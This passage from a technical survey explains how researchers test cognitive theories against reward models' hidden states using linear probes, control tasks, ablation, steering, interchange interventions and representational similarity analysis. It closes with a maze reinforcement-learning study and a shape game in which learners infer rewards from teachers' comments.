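$$\sum_i \left(y_i - v^{\top}h_i - c\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$$

The first part penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises large weights, and λ sets the balance between them. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the prediction depends only on how far a state lies along it. More flexible probes exist, but *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a flexible enough probe can recover anything computable from the input. Such a probe might therefore compute the theory's variable itself instead of finding it in the network.

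*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) applies the procedure to reward models, although its targets were five quality dimensions from a rubric rather than variables from a cognitive theory. The researchers trained two language models on 95,017 preference pairs, froze them, and fitted a linear probe for each dimension. The smaller model supplied 30,720 numbers per answer. They rescaled each number using its average and spread in the training answers only, so the test answers could not influence the probes.

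A probe with many adjustable values can fit a small set of examples perfectly by chance. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted each probe's 2,049 adjustable values to just 64 sentences. To test whether the resulting directions were reliable, he redrew the training sentences 200 times and refitted the probes. In the smallest model, the directions were mostly stable in the last 10 of 16 layers but less stable in the earlier ones.

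The test conversations should come from people and topics that the probe has not seen. If comments by the same user appear in both the training and test sets, the probe may learn that this user is easily pleased and often writes "perfect!!". Topics matter too, since *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that a language model's internal distinction between true and false statements varied in robustness by topic and tended to be less robust on topics with especially long statements.

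### Why high accuracy is weak evidence

A probe can do well even on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance, using a language model with random weights. Such a network still produces different hidden states for different words, so a probe can learn which words go with good reviews. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

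A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that identified parts of speech in the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task:

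| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equally good on the real labels, but the more flexible one could memorise almost any labelling.

Many variables in cognitive models are continuous, so accuracy does not apply. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) instead shuffles the target values among the examples, refits the probe ten times, and calculates

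$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real target}}{\text{error on the shuffled target}}$$

If the errors are 0.03 and 0.12, the result is 0.75. Shuffling detects memorisation only if items recur. If every comment appears once, the shuffled values of the training comments don't help predict those of the test comments, so even a probe that memorises everything will fail. A researcher studying praise could therefore assign a random value to "yes, that's the one" and repeat the comment, with the same value, in many conversations.

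*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the network's weights were random too, so the control result depends on the network as well as the probe. High selectivity also doesn't show that a probe reads the intended variable. A probe for approval that in fact reads sentiment would be selective, because random labels have nothing to do with sentiment. For theory-based probes, then, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the target property.

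The network may also have encoded the variable before preference training. To see what reward training added, a researcher can fit the same kind of probe to the base model, using the same conversations, layers and test set. Suppose the probe explains 20% of the variation in the target in a network with random weights, 55% in the base model and 58% in the reward model. Then almost everything the probe can read in the reward model was already readable in the base model. A rise from 55% to 75% would suggest that reward training made the variable easier to read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparisons of this kind, including with partly trained versions of the same network. Reblitz-Richardson compared probes for moral content at different stages of training and found that their average accuracy rose from 51% before training to 73% after 1,000 steps and 97% after 5,000.

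The variable may still affect the score even if a probe decodes it equally well from the base model and the reward model, because reward training might leave the variable unchanged and connect it to the reward head. The network may also encode the variable when a probe fails to find it, either at another layer or token or in a nonlinear form.

Other properties of the text can mislead a probe as well. Comments that mark an action as correct are usually cheerful and short, so a probe trained on them may read cheerfulness or length. One remedy is to predict the target from these properties first, and then probe for what remains:

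$$y_i = b_0 + b_1\,\text{sentiment}_i + b_2\,\text{length}_i + b_{\text{topic}(i)} + e_i$$

The remainder *e* is the part of the theory's value that sentiment, length and topic do not predict. For example, "Nice try!" is short and cheerful, so the equation might give it 0.8, but it means the assistant's action was wrong, so the theory might give it 0.1. The remainder is then −0.7, which a probe that detects only cheerfulness cannot predict. The method removes only the linear effects of features the researcher has measured. It may also remove too much, because approving of an action often makes a user sound cheerful.

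A second remedy is to compare the probe with a predictor that sees only the text's surface. *Excess Separability* requires the strongest such predictor a researcher can build. *Structured but Silent* (2026) ran a similar test on probes that predict which abilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on a language model's hidden states beat a classifier that only counted words by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the property.

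Writing the material so that confounds cannot predict the variable is better still. Reblitz-Richardson paired each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. But he did not control for emotion, and moral sentences tend to be emotional, so his probes may have partly detected how emotional a sentence was.

Even without such confounds, a probe's results may fit a rival theory equally well. In a friendly conversation, the probability that an action is correct and the running total of praise usually rise together. If the two targets have a correlation of 0.95, a network that contains only one of them predicts about 90% of the variation in the other. The researcher needs conversations like the dog's loop, in which the two targets diverge. There, separate probes for the two targets should perform differently, and a probe for their difference directly tests whether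 the network distinguishes them. This only helps with rival theories that someone has thought of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers have no systematic way to choose which candidate explanations to test.

Theories also predict how their variables relate to one another. Reblitz-Richardson's probes came from Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into six kinds, such as care and loyalty. All six probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, on only 8 to 16 test sentences each. The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another, but the probes' directions did not divide this way at any layer. In the smallest model, care and sanctity, which belong to different groups, were close together in 10 of 16 layers. The test was weak because six items can be split into two groups of three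 in only ten ways, so even a perfect fit could not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Still, perfect accuracy on all six labels was little evidence of whether the network organises morality as the theory does.

### Changing the hidden state

To test whether a network uses what a probe finds, a researcher has to change the hidden state and rerun the rest of the network. If *r* is the reward model's score and *h*′ the altered state, the effect is

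$$\Delta r = r(h') - r(h)$$

Ablation removes a variable. With $\hat{v}$ for the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the altered state is

$$h' = h - (\hat{v}^{\top}h)\,\hat{v}$$

In the three-number reward model from the first section, ablating the second entry by setting it to zero lowers the chosen answer's score from 1.9 to 0.9. Researchers sometimes substitute an average value instead, because zero may be unusual for the network.

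Steering adds some of the direction instead:

$$h' = h + \alpha\hat{v}$$

Adding $\alpha\hat{v}$ to the final hidden state changes the score by $\alpha w^{\top}\hat{v}$, where *w* is the weight vector of the reward head, so the effect can be calculated without running the model. This calculation does not work at earlier layers.

Both methods can mislead. Networks often have several routes to the same output, so removing one may change little because another compensates. A direction for "the user thinks this step was correct" may also contain some general approval. If so, adding it will raise the score of almost any answer.

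Swapping is more precise. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies part of the hidden state from one, the source, into the run on the other, the base. For a single direction, this gives

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \left[\hat{v}^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\right]\hat{v}$$

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the subtotal somewhere, and then adds the third. The researcher runs it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, and copies the supposed subtotal from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct sum for either input.

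When the network and the hypothesis give the same output after every such swap, the hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler model with the same causal structure. The method suits cognitive models because they consist of several variables joined by equations, which predict a specific output for each swap, including swaps that should change nothing. Ablation and steering usually test only whether one variable matters and in which direction. Geiger and colleagues suggest cognitive science as a source of hypotheses.

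The method was tested on two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. One got 88% of the problems right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the structure of a logical model of the task. The other got 46% right and showed no such structure. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network follows the hypothesized structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that computes "A and B" correctly for all four inputs but matches the hypothesis in only 26 of 32 swaps.

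A researcher must still find where the network keeps the variable. The probe's direction is one candidate. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes another method, distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the hidden state that makes swaps produce the predicted outputs. Because the search trains on those outputs, it can succeed too easily. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every network matches every hypothesis if the search may use any reversible transformation. In one experiment, they achieved 100% accuracy on swaps in language models with random weights.

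Restricting the search to linear transformations helps but does not solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes how a swap can link two unrelated directions. Suppose one entry of the hidden state records whether a sentence's subject is a man (−1) or a woman (+1), and another makes the next verb singular or plural. The network never uses gender to choose the verb. A researcher swaps along a direction halfway between the two entries, with "the woman" as the source and "the man" as the base. The gender values differ by 2, and the formula splits this difference equally, moving each entry by 1. The change in the second entry can make the verb plural, so the swap seems to show that gender controls verb number.

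The researchers produced this effect in a real language model. They also found what looked like a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition, which would have been a plausible discovery. But removing the two directions involved only reduced the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly needed them to add. This kind of ablation is a useful check on any successful swap, although a small drop in accuracy could also mean that another part of the network compensated.

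Swaps can also create hidden states that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. If natural states fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but taking the first entry from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside. Such a state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but if it activates a part of the network that normally stays inactive, the output may match the theory for the wrong reason. Nadaf's library includes a check that flags altered states far from the usual range.

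Testing a theory by swapping inputs requires pairs that differ only in the variable the theory describes. For reward models, the preferred and rejected answers are an obvious pair, but they usually differ in many ways at once, so swapping them reveals little about any one variable.

### A design for the blue-and-square example

The blue-and-square example can provide such pairs, though the design described here is only a proposal. A prompt tells the reward model that a teacher likes only blue things, only squares, or both, and that each taste is equally common. The teacher has three buttons, marked "blue is good", "squares are good" and "both are good", and must press one if a true sentence is available. The prompt also says which buttons work and that the teacher pressed "blue is good". The assistant then picks an object.

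The theories disagree about the value of a red square, which is worth one point if the teacher likes squares and nothing otherwise. The table compares the literal listener, a listener who assumes that the teacher picks a true sentence at random, and pragmatic listeners who assume a moderately careful teacher (α = 1) or a very careful one (α = 4):

| Buttons that work | Literal | Random true sentence | Pragmatic, α = 1 | Pragmatic, α = 4 |
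|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| All but "both are good" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All but "squares are good" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Only "blue is good" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two middle rows make the most useful pair. Each prompt has one broken button, so the two can contain the same words in a different order. The first two listeners value the red square equally in both, and only the pragmatic listeners value it differently. If "both are good" works, a teacher who likes both would probably have pressed it, so pressing "blue is good" suggests that squares are worthless. Saying that the teacher chooses words very carefully should widen this difference but leave the second and fourth rows unchanged.

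The literal value is the same in every row, so a probe for it would have no variation to learn from. Changing how common each taste is would make the literal value vary. If half of all teachers like both, and a quarter have each of the other two tastes, the literal value rises from 0.50 to 0.67. With all buttons working and α = 1, the pragmatic value rises from 0.20 to 0.36. The researcher would repeat the prompts with many other features, such as striped things and cups, and test the probe on features and phrasings that were not in its training data.

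The probe should read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the assistant's answer, because the state there does not depend on which answer follows. If the network represents the pragmatic belief, a probe for that belief should separate the two middle rows on new features and perform better than probes for the other listeners' values. Running the same probe on the base model would show whether this ability came from reward training.

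To test whether the score depends on the pragmatic variable, the researcher compares the scores of two answers to the same prompt, "the red square" and "the red circle". The circle is worthless under all three tastes, so the gap between the scores measures how much the reward model values squares. Prompts that state the probability, such as "there is a 20% chance that the teacher likes squares", would show how large a gap to expect. If the gap on those prompts is 3 points for each point of expected value, then with α = 1 the gap on the original prompts should be 0.6 when all buttons work and 1.0 when "both are good" is broken. If the gap does not vary with the buttons, the score does not depend on the pragmatic variable, even if a probe can read it.

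If the gap does vary, the researcher can copy the hidden state's component along the probe's direction from a prompt with the broken button into one where all buttons work. The gap for the red square should rise from 0.6 to 1.0. The gap between a blue circle and a red circle should stay at 3, because the teacher says in both prompts that blue is good. Copying between two prompts with different wording but the same pragmatic value should change neither gap.

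A harder test concerns an earlier step in the theory, the probability that a teacher who likes both would press "blue is good". With α = 1 and equally common tastes, this is 0.5 when "both are good" is broken. The researcher finds a direction for this probability and copies it into a prompt where all buttons work and half of all teachers like both. The pragmatic listener should now combine the new probability with the old information about how common the tastes are:

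$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1} = 0.5$$

The predicted gap is 1.5 points after the swap. It should be about 1.1 before the swap and 1.0 in the source prompt, so if the network copied the source's final answer, the gap would shrink instead of growing.

If these swaps succeed, ablating the same directions should make the red square's gap less sensitive to which buttons work. If ablation doesn't have this effect, either the swap has linked unrelated directions or the network has a second way to compute the same belief. If a swap raises the score for blue as well as for squares, the direction probably represents general approval rather than a belief about squares.

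## Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis tests whether a network's hidden states are close together for items that are similar according to a theory, and far apart for items that are different. It compares whole arrangements of items, whereas a linear probe searches for one variable at a time. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced the method in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to compare brain scans with computer models of vision. Nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which point in a scan, but the method does not require matching them. A researcher can measure how differently a brain responds to a face and a house, do the same for the model, and compare the results.

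### The procedure

To apply the method to a reward model, a researcher chooses a set of items, such as users' comments, and records a hidden state for each. The distances between these states go into a square table called a dissimilarity matrix, with one row and one column per item. The diagonal contains only zeros and the lower half repeats the upper half, so all the information is in the upper triangle. For *n* items, this triangle has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 cells, or 190 for twenty comments.

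The theory provides another matrix of distances between the same items. If the theory sorts comments into kinds, the distance might be 0 for two comments of the same kind and 1 otherwise. If it assigns numbers, the distance can be the difference between the two numbers. In the design with the broken buttons, the pragmatic listener's belief is 0.20 after one prompt and 0.33 after another, so the distance between those prompts is 0.13.

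The researcher then correlates the two upper triangles. Most theories predict which pairs should be further apart, but not by how much, so Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend correlations that use only rank order. Spearman's correlation is a common choice. When some theories predict many ties, as a theory that sorts items into kinds does, they prefer Kendall's tau-a:

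$$\tau_A=\frac{\text{pairs of cells in the same order}-\text{pairs of cells in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs of cells}}$$

The choice of correlation coefficient can change which theory fits best. In a simulation with a known correct theory, two cruder theories based only on picture categories scored higher than the correct one under Spearman's correlation, but the correct one scored highest under Kendall's tau-a.

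An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because the cells are not independent. One odd comment among twenty affects 19 of the 190 distances. The researcher instead uses the Mantel test, which shuffles the item labels of one matrix, moving whole rows and columns together, and recalculates the correlation thousands of times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the original. Six items have only 720 orderings, which is too few, so Nili and colleagues give seven items as the minimum, but their software requires 20.

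A correlation of 0.4 means little unless the researcher knows how high it could have been. The noise ceiling estimates the correlation that the true theory would reach, given the noise in the data. In brain research, researchers estimate its upper bound by correlating each person's matrix with the average of all the matrices, and its lower bound by leaving that person's matrix out of the average. For reward models, copies trained from different random starting points could take the place of people. A theory that reaches 0.4 misses something the copies share if the ceiling lies between 0.7 and 0.8, but it does about as well as any theory could if the ceiling lies between 0.4 and 0.5.

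### Four pieces of feedback

Suppose the items are "good job", "bad move", "blue is good" and "yellow is bad". One theory groups them by form: the first two evaluate an action, and the others describe a feature of the world. A rival theory groups them by sentiment. With the comments in that order, the theories' matrices are

$$D_{\text{form}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad D_{\text{sentiment}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&1\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\1&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

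The table lists the six cells of each upper triangle beside the distances from a network. The network's distances are invented for this example.

| Pair | Form | Sentiment | Network (invented) | Network's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good job", "bad move" | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 |
| "good job", "blue is good" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| "good job", "yellow is bad" | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| "bad move", "blue is good" | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
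| "bad move", "yellow is bad" | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 4 |
| "blue is good", "yellow is bad" | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between ranks, with tied cells sharing their average rank. Each theory therefore has two cells at rank 1.5 and four at 4.5. The network's correlation with the form theory is 12/√(17.5 × 12) ≈ 0.83, and its correlation with the sentiment theory is exactly 0.

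It would be wrong to conclude that the network ignores sentiment. Among the four pairs that differ in form, the two with matching sentiment are closer (0.5 and 0.6) than the two with opposite sentiment (0.8 and 0.9). The plain correlation misses this because the two theories are themselves correlated, at −0.5. No pair here matches in both form and sentiment, so the pairs that form pulls together all count against the sentiment theory. A partial correlation corrects for this. With *N* for the network, *F* for form and *S* for sentiment, it is

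$$r_{NS\cdot F}=\frac{r_{NS}-r_{NF}\,r_{FS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{NF}^2)(1-r_{FS}^2)}}=\frac{0-0.83\times(-0.5)}{\sqrt{(1-0.69)(1-0.25)}}\approx 0.85$$

If a network arranged the comments just as strongly by form, but only by form, its expected correlation with the sentiment theory would be 0.83 × (−0.5) ≈ −0.41. The observed value of 0 is well above that. Swapping *F* and *S* in the formula gives 0.96 for form, so this network appears to organise the comments by both properties, and mainly by form.

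Four items are too few to establish this statistically. The labels can be shuffled in 24 ways, but these produce only three different form matrices, with correlations of 0.83, 0 and −0.83. A third of all shuffles therefore match the real result, so the p-value is 0.33. More items would also make the theories easier to separate. Using two comments of each kind instead of one shrinks the correlation between the theories from −0.5 to −0.17.

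### What the arrangement adds to a probe

Separate probes for form and sentiment could both be perfectly accurate on this network and on one that arranged the comments mainly by sentiment, but the two networks would have different dissimilarity matrices. This makes the matrix useful for testing theories about the relationships among many variables, such as the theory that human values form a circle with compatible values side by side. Researchers can also compare the matrix with people's judgements of similarity, without having to name the variables behind those judgements. Comparing the matrix with a fixed theory requires no training, so there are no probe weights that could memorise the items.

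Researchers can also directly compare two networks, such as a base model and the reward model built on it. Differences between their matrices would show which distinctions preference training had enlarged or reduced. This check is useful because base models measurably affect how reward models score responses.

Related measures use the same hidden states differently. According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), centred kernel alignment is a close relative of representational similarity analysis. In its linear form, the researcher subtracts the average hidden state, calculates the dot product of every pair of items, and compares the resulting matrices, *K* and *L*:

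$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

Centered kernel alignment uses the sizes of the matrix entries as well as their order, and it includes the diagonal, which compares each item with itself. The diagonal causes a bias when hidden states have thousands of dimensions and there are few items. Random states are then almost at right angles to one another, so each item resembles only itself, and two unrelated networks produce nearly the same matrix. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that independent random data can push the standard measure to its maximum. A debiased version removes the problem.

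Procrustes comparison works on the points themselves. If *X* and *Y* hold the coordinates of the same items in two systems, the researcher finds the rotation or reflection *Q* that brings them closest together:

$$\min_Q \lVert X-YQ\rVert^2$$

Comparing a model with a theory dimension by dimension requires the theory to supply coordinates, not just distances, but it can show which dimensions agree. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. They turned the ratings into an eight-dimensional map and aligned it with a map based on human ratings, allowing each dimension to stretch. The aligned positions had a correlation of 0.93 for lightness but only 0.32 for red–green hue. When the model's map had ten dimensions, the correlation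 for hue rose to 0.80, so the model's ratings did reflect hue, but across more dimensions. A single correlation between whole similarity matrices would not have shown this difference between lightness and hue. It can also understate agreement when two systems use the same dimensions but weight them differently.

Similar overall scores can also hide disagreement on individual dimensions. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, collected ratings of 766 words on ten dimensions from people and from five language models, and used them to predict how listeners' brain activity follows a storyteller's. The human and model ratings performed about equally well overall, but they diverged most on animacy, emotion and socialness, the dimensions closest to what feedback is about.

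### Misleading matches and mismatches

Form is confounded with word count in the four comments. Both evaluations have two words and both descriptions have three, so a theory based on word count predicts the same matrix as the form theory, and partial correlation cannot separate identical matrices. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that systems which classify objects differently can easily get high similarity scores. They recommend varying the items in ways the theory motivates. Here, that means adding comments such as "that was good", an evaluation with three words, and "blue's good", a description with two.

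Even with well-chosen items, the theory with the highest correlation may be wrong. Nili and colleagues call a significant correlation "a very low bar", because many theories explain some of the variation, and urge researchers to compare several. Researchers can test such a comparison in advance by simulating data from each candidate theory and checking whether the analysis identifies the theory that produced them. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) did this with neural networks, using simulated judgements about triplets of items. The analysis identified the right network less than 80% of the time, even with millions of triplets.

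Results also depend on the distance measure. For example, suppose three hidden states are (1, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 1). The straight-line distance from the first state is 2 to the second and 1 to the third. Cosine distance depends only on direction, and it reverses the order, giving 0 to the second and 0.29 to the third. If the reward head's weights are (1, 0), the scores are 1, 3 and 1. The first and second states therefore get different scores despite a cosine distance of 0, while the first and third get the same score despite a cosine distance of 0.29. A researcher should therefore choose the measure for a stated reason before seeing the results, and report whether the conclusion holds under other measures.

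A few prominent features can dominate the distances. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to give two answers about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy answer repeated one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to give both answers perfectly on new lists. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one only about 5%. Average squared distance is proportional to variance, so the easy answer contributed roughly ten times as much to it. Networks trained to give both answers looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one.

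In a reward model, topic and length may be like the easy answer. A pragmatic belief is more like the hard answer because it depends on both which buttons work and which one the teacher pressed. A correlation near zero would then be poor evidence that the belief is absent. The researcher can limit the comparison to prompts with the same topic and wording, and train a probe for the belief before ruling it out. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a new similarity measure alone would solve the problem, since they found a similar bias with cosine similarity.

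They also point out that some networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks. A low noise ceiling may therefore mean that networks compute the same thing in different ways, and a theory that reaches the ceiling may still miss part of what all the networks do.

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives a simple case in which the matrices differ but function does not. Four units encode a direction on a circle. Each responds most strongly to one preferred direction, and the preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. If they are north, east, south and west, the responses to north and east have a similarity of 0. Turning every preferred direction by 45 degrees raises that similarity to 0.5, although a linear readout can recover the direction perfectly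 in both cases. The choice of test items can hide or exaggerate such differences. Training several networks from different starting points and repeating the analysis on resampled items shows how much the matrix varies for reasons unrelated to the theory.

The matrix also contains no information about what the rest of the network does with the hidden states. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove for simple linear networks that the method tracks function reliably only when a constraint forces all solutions to have the same similarity matrix. Without such a constraint, networks that compute the same function can have correlations that vary unpredictably. A match between a theory and a dissimilarity matrix is therefore evidence of the second grade at most, like a successful probe. To show that the score depends on the arrangement, the researcher still has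 to change hidden states and measure the effect on the score, for example by moving "good job" along the direction that separates evaluations from descriptions.

### Symmetries in a maze

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) shows how to use representational similarity analysis to test competing hypotheses, although it studies policies rather than reward models. It examines whether networks that solve the same task represent it differently if they learn by different methods. Deep Q-networks (DQN) learn to estimate the total future reward of each action, then choose the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and estimates value only to aid training.

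The researchers defined two ways in which positions in a maze can be alike. In a square of four rooms with the goal at the top right, the top-left and bottom-right rooms are alike by a symmetry of the task, because exchanging "up" and "right" turns one into the other. The two bottom rooms are alike because "up" is a best action in both, although the left one is further from the goal.

The real maze, modelled on one built for mice, required six left-or-right choices to reach the goal. Both networks received an overhead view of it and had the same layers up to their outputs. Once the networks had solved the maze, the researchers recorded the hidden states for every position and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. They then compared the average for each kind of pair with the average for all pairs, before and after training. This is a simpler alternative to a correlation and works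 when a theory specifies only which items are alike.

In the DQN network, task-symmetric positions had similar hidden states, while positions that shared a best action had low similarity. The PPO network showed the reverse. Overlap between the two kinds of pair could have blurred this result, so the researchers measured it:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Pairs of positions that are task-symmetric | 2.4% |
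| Pairs that share a best action | 30% |
| Task-symmetric pairs that also share a best action | 62% |
| Pairs sharing a best action that are also task-symmetric | 5% |

The overlap explains why the DQN showed some similarity between positions with the same best action, but it cannot explain the PPO result, because so few of those pairs were task-symmetric.

DQN also reuses old experience, while PPO learns from its current behaviour. If the learning objective was responsible, a method that estimates values but learns from current behaviour should resemble DQN. The researchers tested this prediction with one such method, SARSA, on a smaller maze, where they also retrained DQN and PPO. SARSA's hidden states followed the task symmetry, as DQN's did.

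The pattern was less clear in other games. In a game where the player balances a pole on a cart, DQN and PPO each produced similar hidden states for situations that called for the same action, but only DQN did so for mirror images. In Pong, DQN's bias toward mirror images was slight.

The researchers also predicted that DQN would transfer better between Atari games that share a mirror symmetry. Pretraining on another game improved DQN's average final score in five of six combinations, though one gain was only 0.01 points. It improved PPO's average in one of six. DQN's exception was the transfer from Space Invaders to Pong, where the axis of symmetry changes and its average fell from 11.78 to 5.89. Each average comes from only three training runs. The researchers call the link between symmetry and transfer a correlation, and they did not alter the symmetry in a network to see whether transfer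 changed.

They then gave a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a written description of a smaller maze. Positions with the same best action had similar hidden states whether the prompt showed the maze as a text drawing of a tree or as a list of connections. Task-symmetric positions had more similar hidden states than other positions at the same depth only when the prompt contained the drawing. A similarity matrix may therefore depend on how the items are presented, so a study of reward models should present each item in several formats.

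The DQN result has another possible explanation. Halvagal and colleagues note that in this maze, the value function has the same symmetry as the task. A network that encoded only how much reward to expect from each position could therefore produce the same pattern without representing any positions as mirror images. A researcher would need positions that are equally valuable but not symmetric to separate the two hypotheses, and could then add differences in value as a third theory matrix.

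## A network that learned rewards from teachers' comments

The shape game built by Sumers and colleagues provides the most direct comparison so far between a reward-learning network and a cognitive theory. They wrote down a theory of what teachers' comments mean, trained a small network on the same kind of comments without building the theory into it, and then examined how the network interpreted them.

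### The game

The researchers recruited 104 pairs of people, each with a teacher and a learner, to play ten rounds, called episodes. In each episode, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a field and collect some of its 20 objects, which were grouped five to a corner. The learner had time to reach only one corner, and so was in effect choosing one of 124 possible collections. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see these values, and the teacher could comment after each episode.

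An object's colour determined whether it added or subtracted points, and its shape determined how many. The researchers made 36 reward functions by reassigning three colours and three shapes, so pink objects added points in some games and subtracted them in others. Both players saw the learner's score after each episode, which gave human learners a clue that the artificial learners, described below, did not get.

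### Three kinds of comment

The theory sorts comments into three types, taken from research on education. Evaluative comments, such as "good job", judge what the learner has just done. Imperative comments, such as "Top left would have been better", name something the learner should have done instead. Descriptive comments, such as "I think Yellow is bad", give information about the features. Of the 1,040 episodes, 63% contained evaluative comments, 34% descriptive and 6% imperative. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to evaluations as the learner improved.

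Every comment also has a sentiment, ζ, which is positive or negative. The theory treats it as a noisy report of how much the teacher values whatever the comment is about:

$$\zeta\sim\mathcal{N}(f^{\top}w,\ \sigma^2)$$

Here *w* is the list of weights the learner wants to know, σ² is the amount of noise, and *f* lists the features the comment refers to. The kind of comment determines *f*:

$$f=\begin{cases}\text{counts of the objects the learner just collected} & \text{if evaluative}\\ \text{counts of the objects the teacher points to} & \text{if imperative}\\ \text{1 for each feature named, 0 for the rest} & \text{if descriptive}\end{cases}$$

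The learner infers the weights by Bayesian linear regression. It starts with an estimate of 0 for every weight and a variance of 25, which puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10. With μ for the current estimates and Σ for the table of their variances and covariances, each comment changes the estimates to

$$\mu'=\mu+\frac{\Sigma f\,(\zeta-f^{\top}\mu)}{f^{\top}\Sigma f+\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the learner collects two pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which has a sentiment of +17. The entries of *f* are scaled to add up to 1, so they are 2/3 for pink squares and 1/3 for yellow circles. With σ² = 0.5, the estimates rise to 19.7 for pink squares and 9.8 for yellow circles. No object is worth more than 10, so the first estimate is too high and the second is just below the maximum, but only their relative sizes affect what the learner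 collects.

The teacher then writes "I think Yellow is bad", with a sentiment of −16. If the only yellow objects are circles, the estimate for yellow circles falls to −15.4. The estimate for pink squares rises to 31.8, although the comment did not mention them, because the earlier praise must have been for the squares. The regression can infer this because Σ records that the two estimates came from the same comment.

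### Two hand-built learners

To apply the theory to real messages, the researchers split each message at punctuation marks and measured the sentiment of each piece with VADER, a program designed for social media posts. They sorted the pieces into the three kinds with a classifier trained on 685 labelled comments from pilot experiments, and used hand-written rules to find names of colours, shapes and corners. They called the result the literal learner.

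The literal learner misinterprets some ordinary remarks. Teachers often wrote only "pink circles", meaning that pink circles are good. If VADER scores that comment as neutral, the learner treats it as evidence that pink circles are worth nothing. The resulting estimate also has little uncertainty, because one such comment reduces its variance from 25 to about 0.5.

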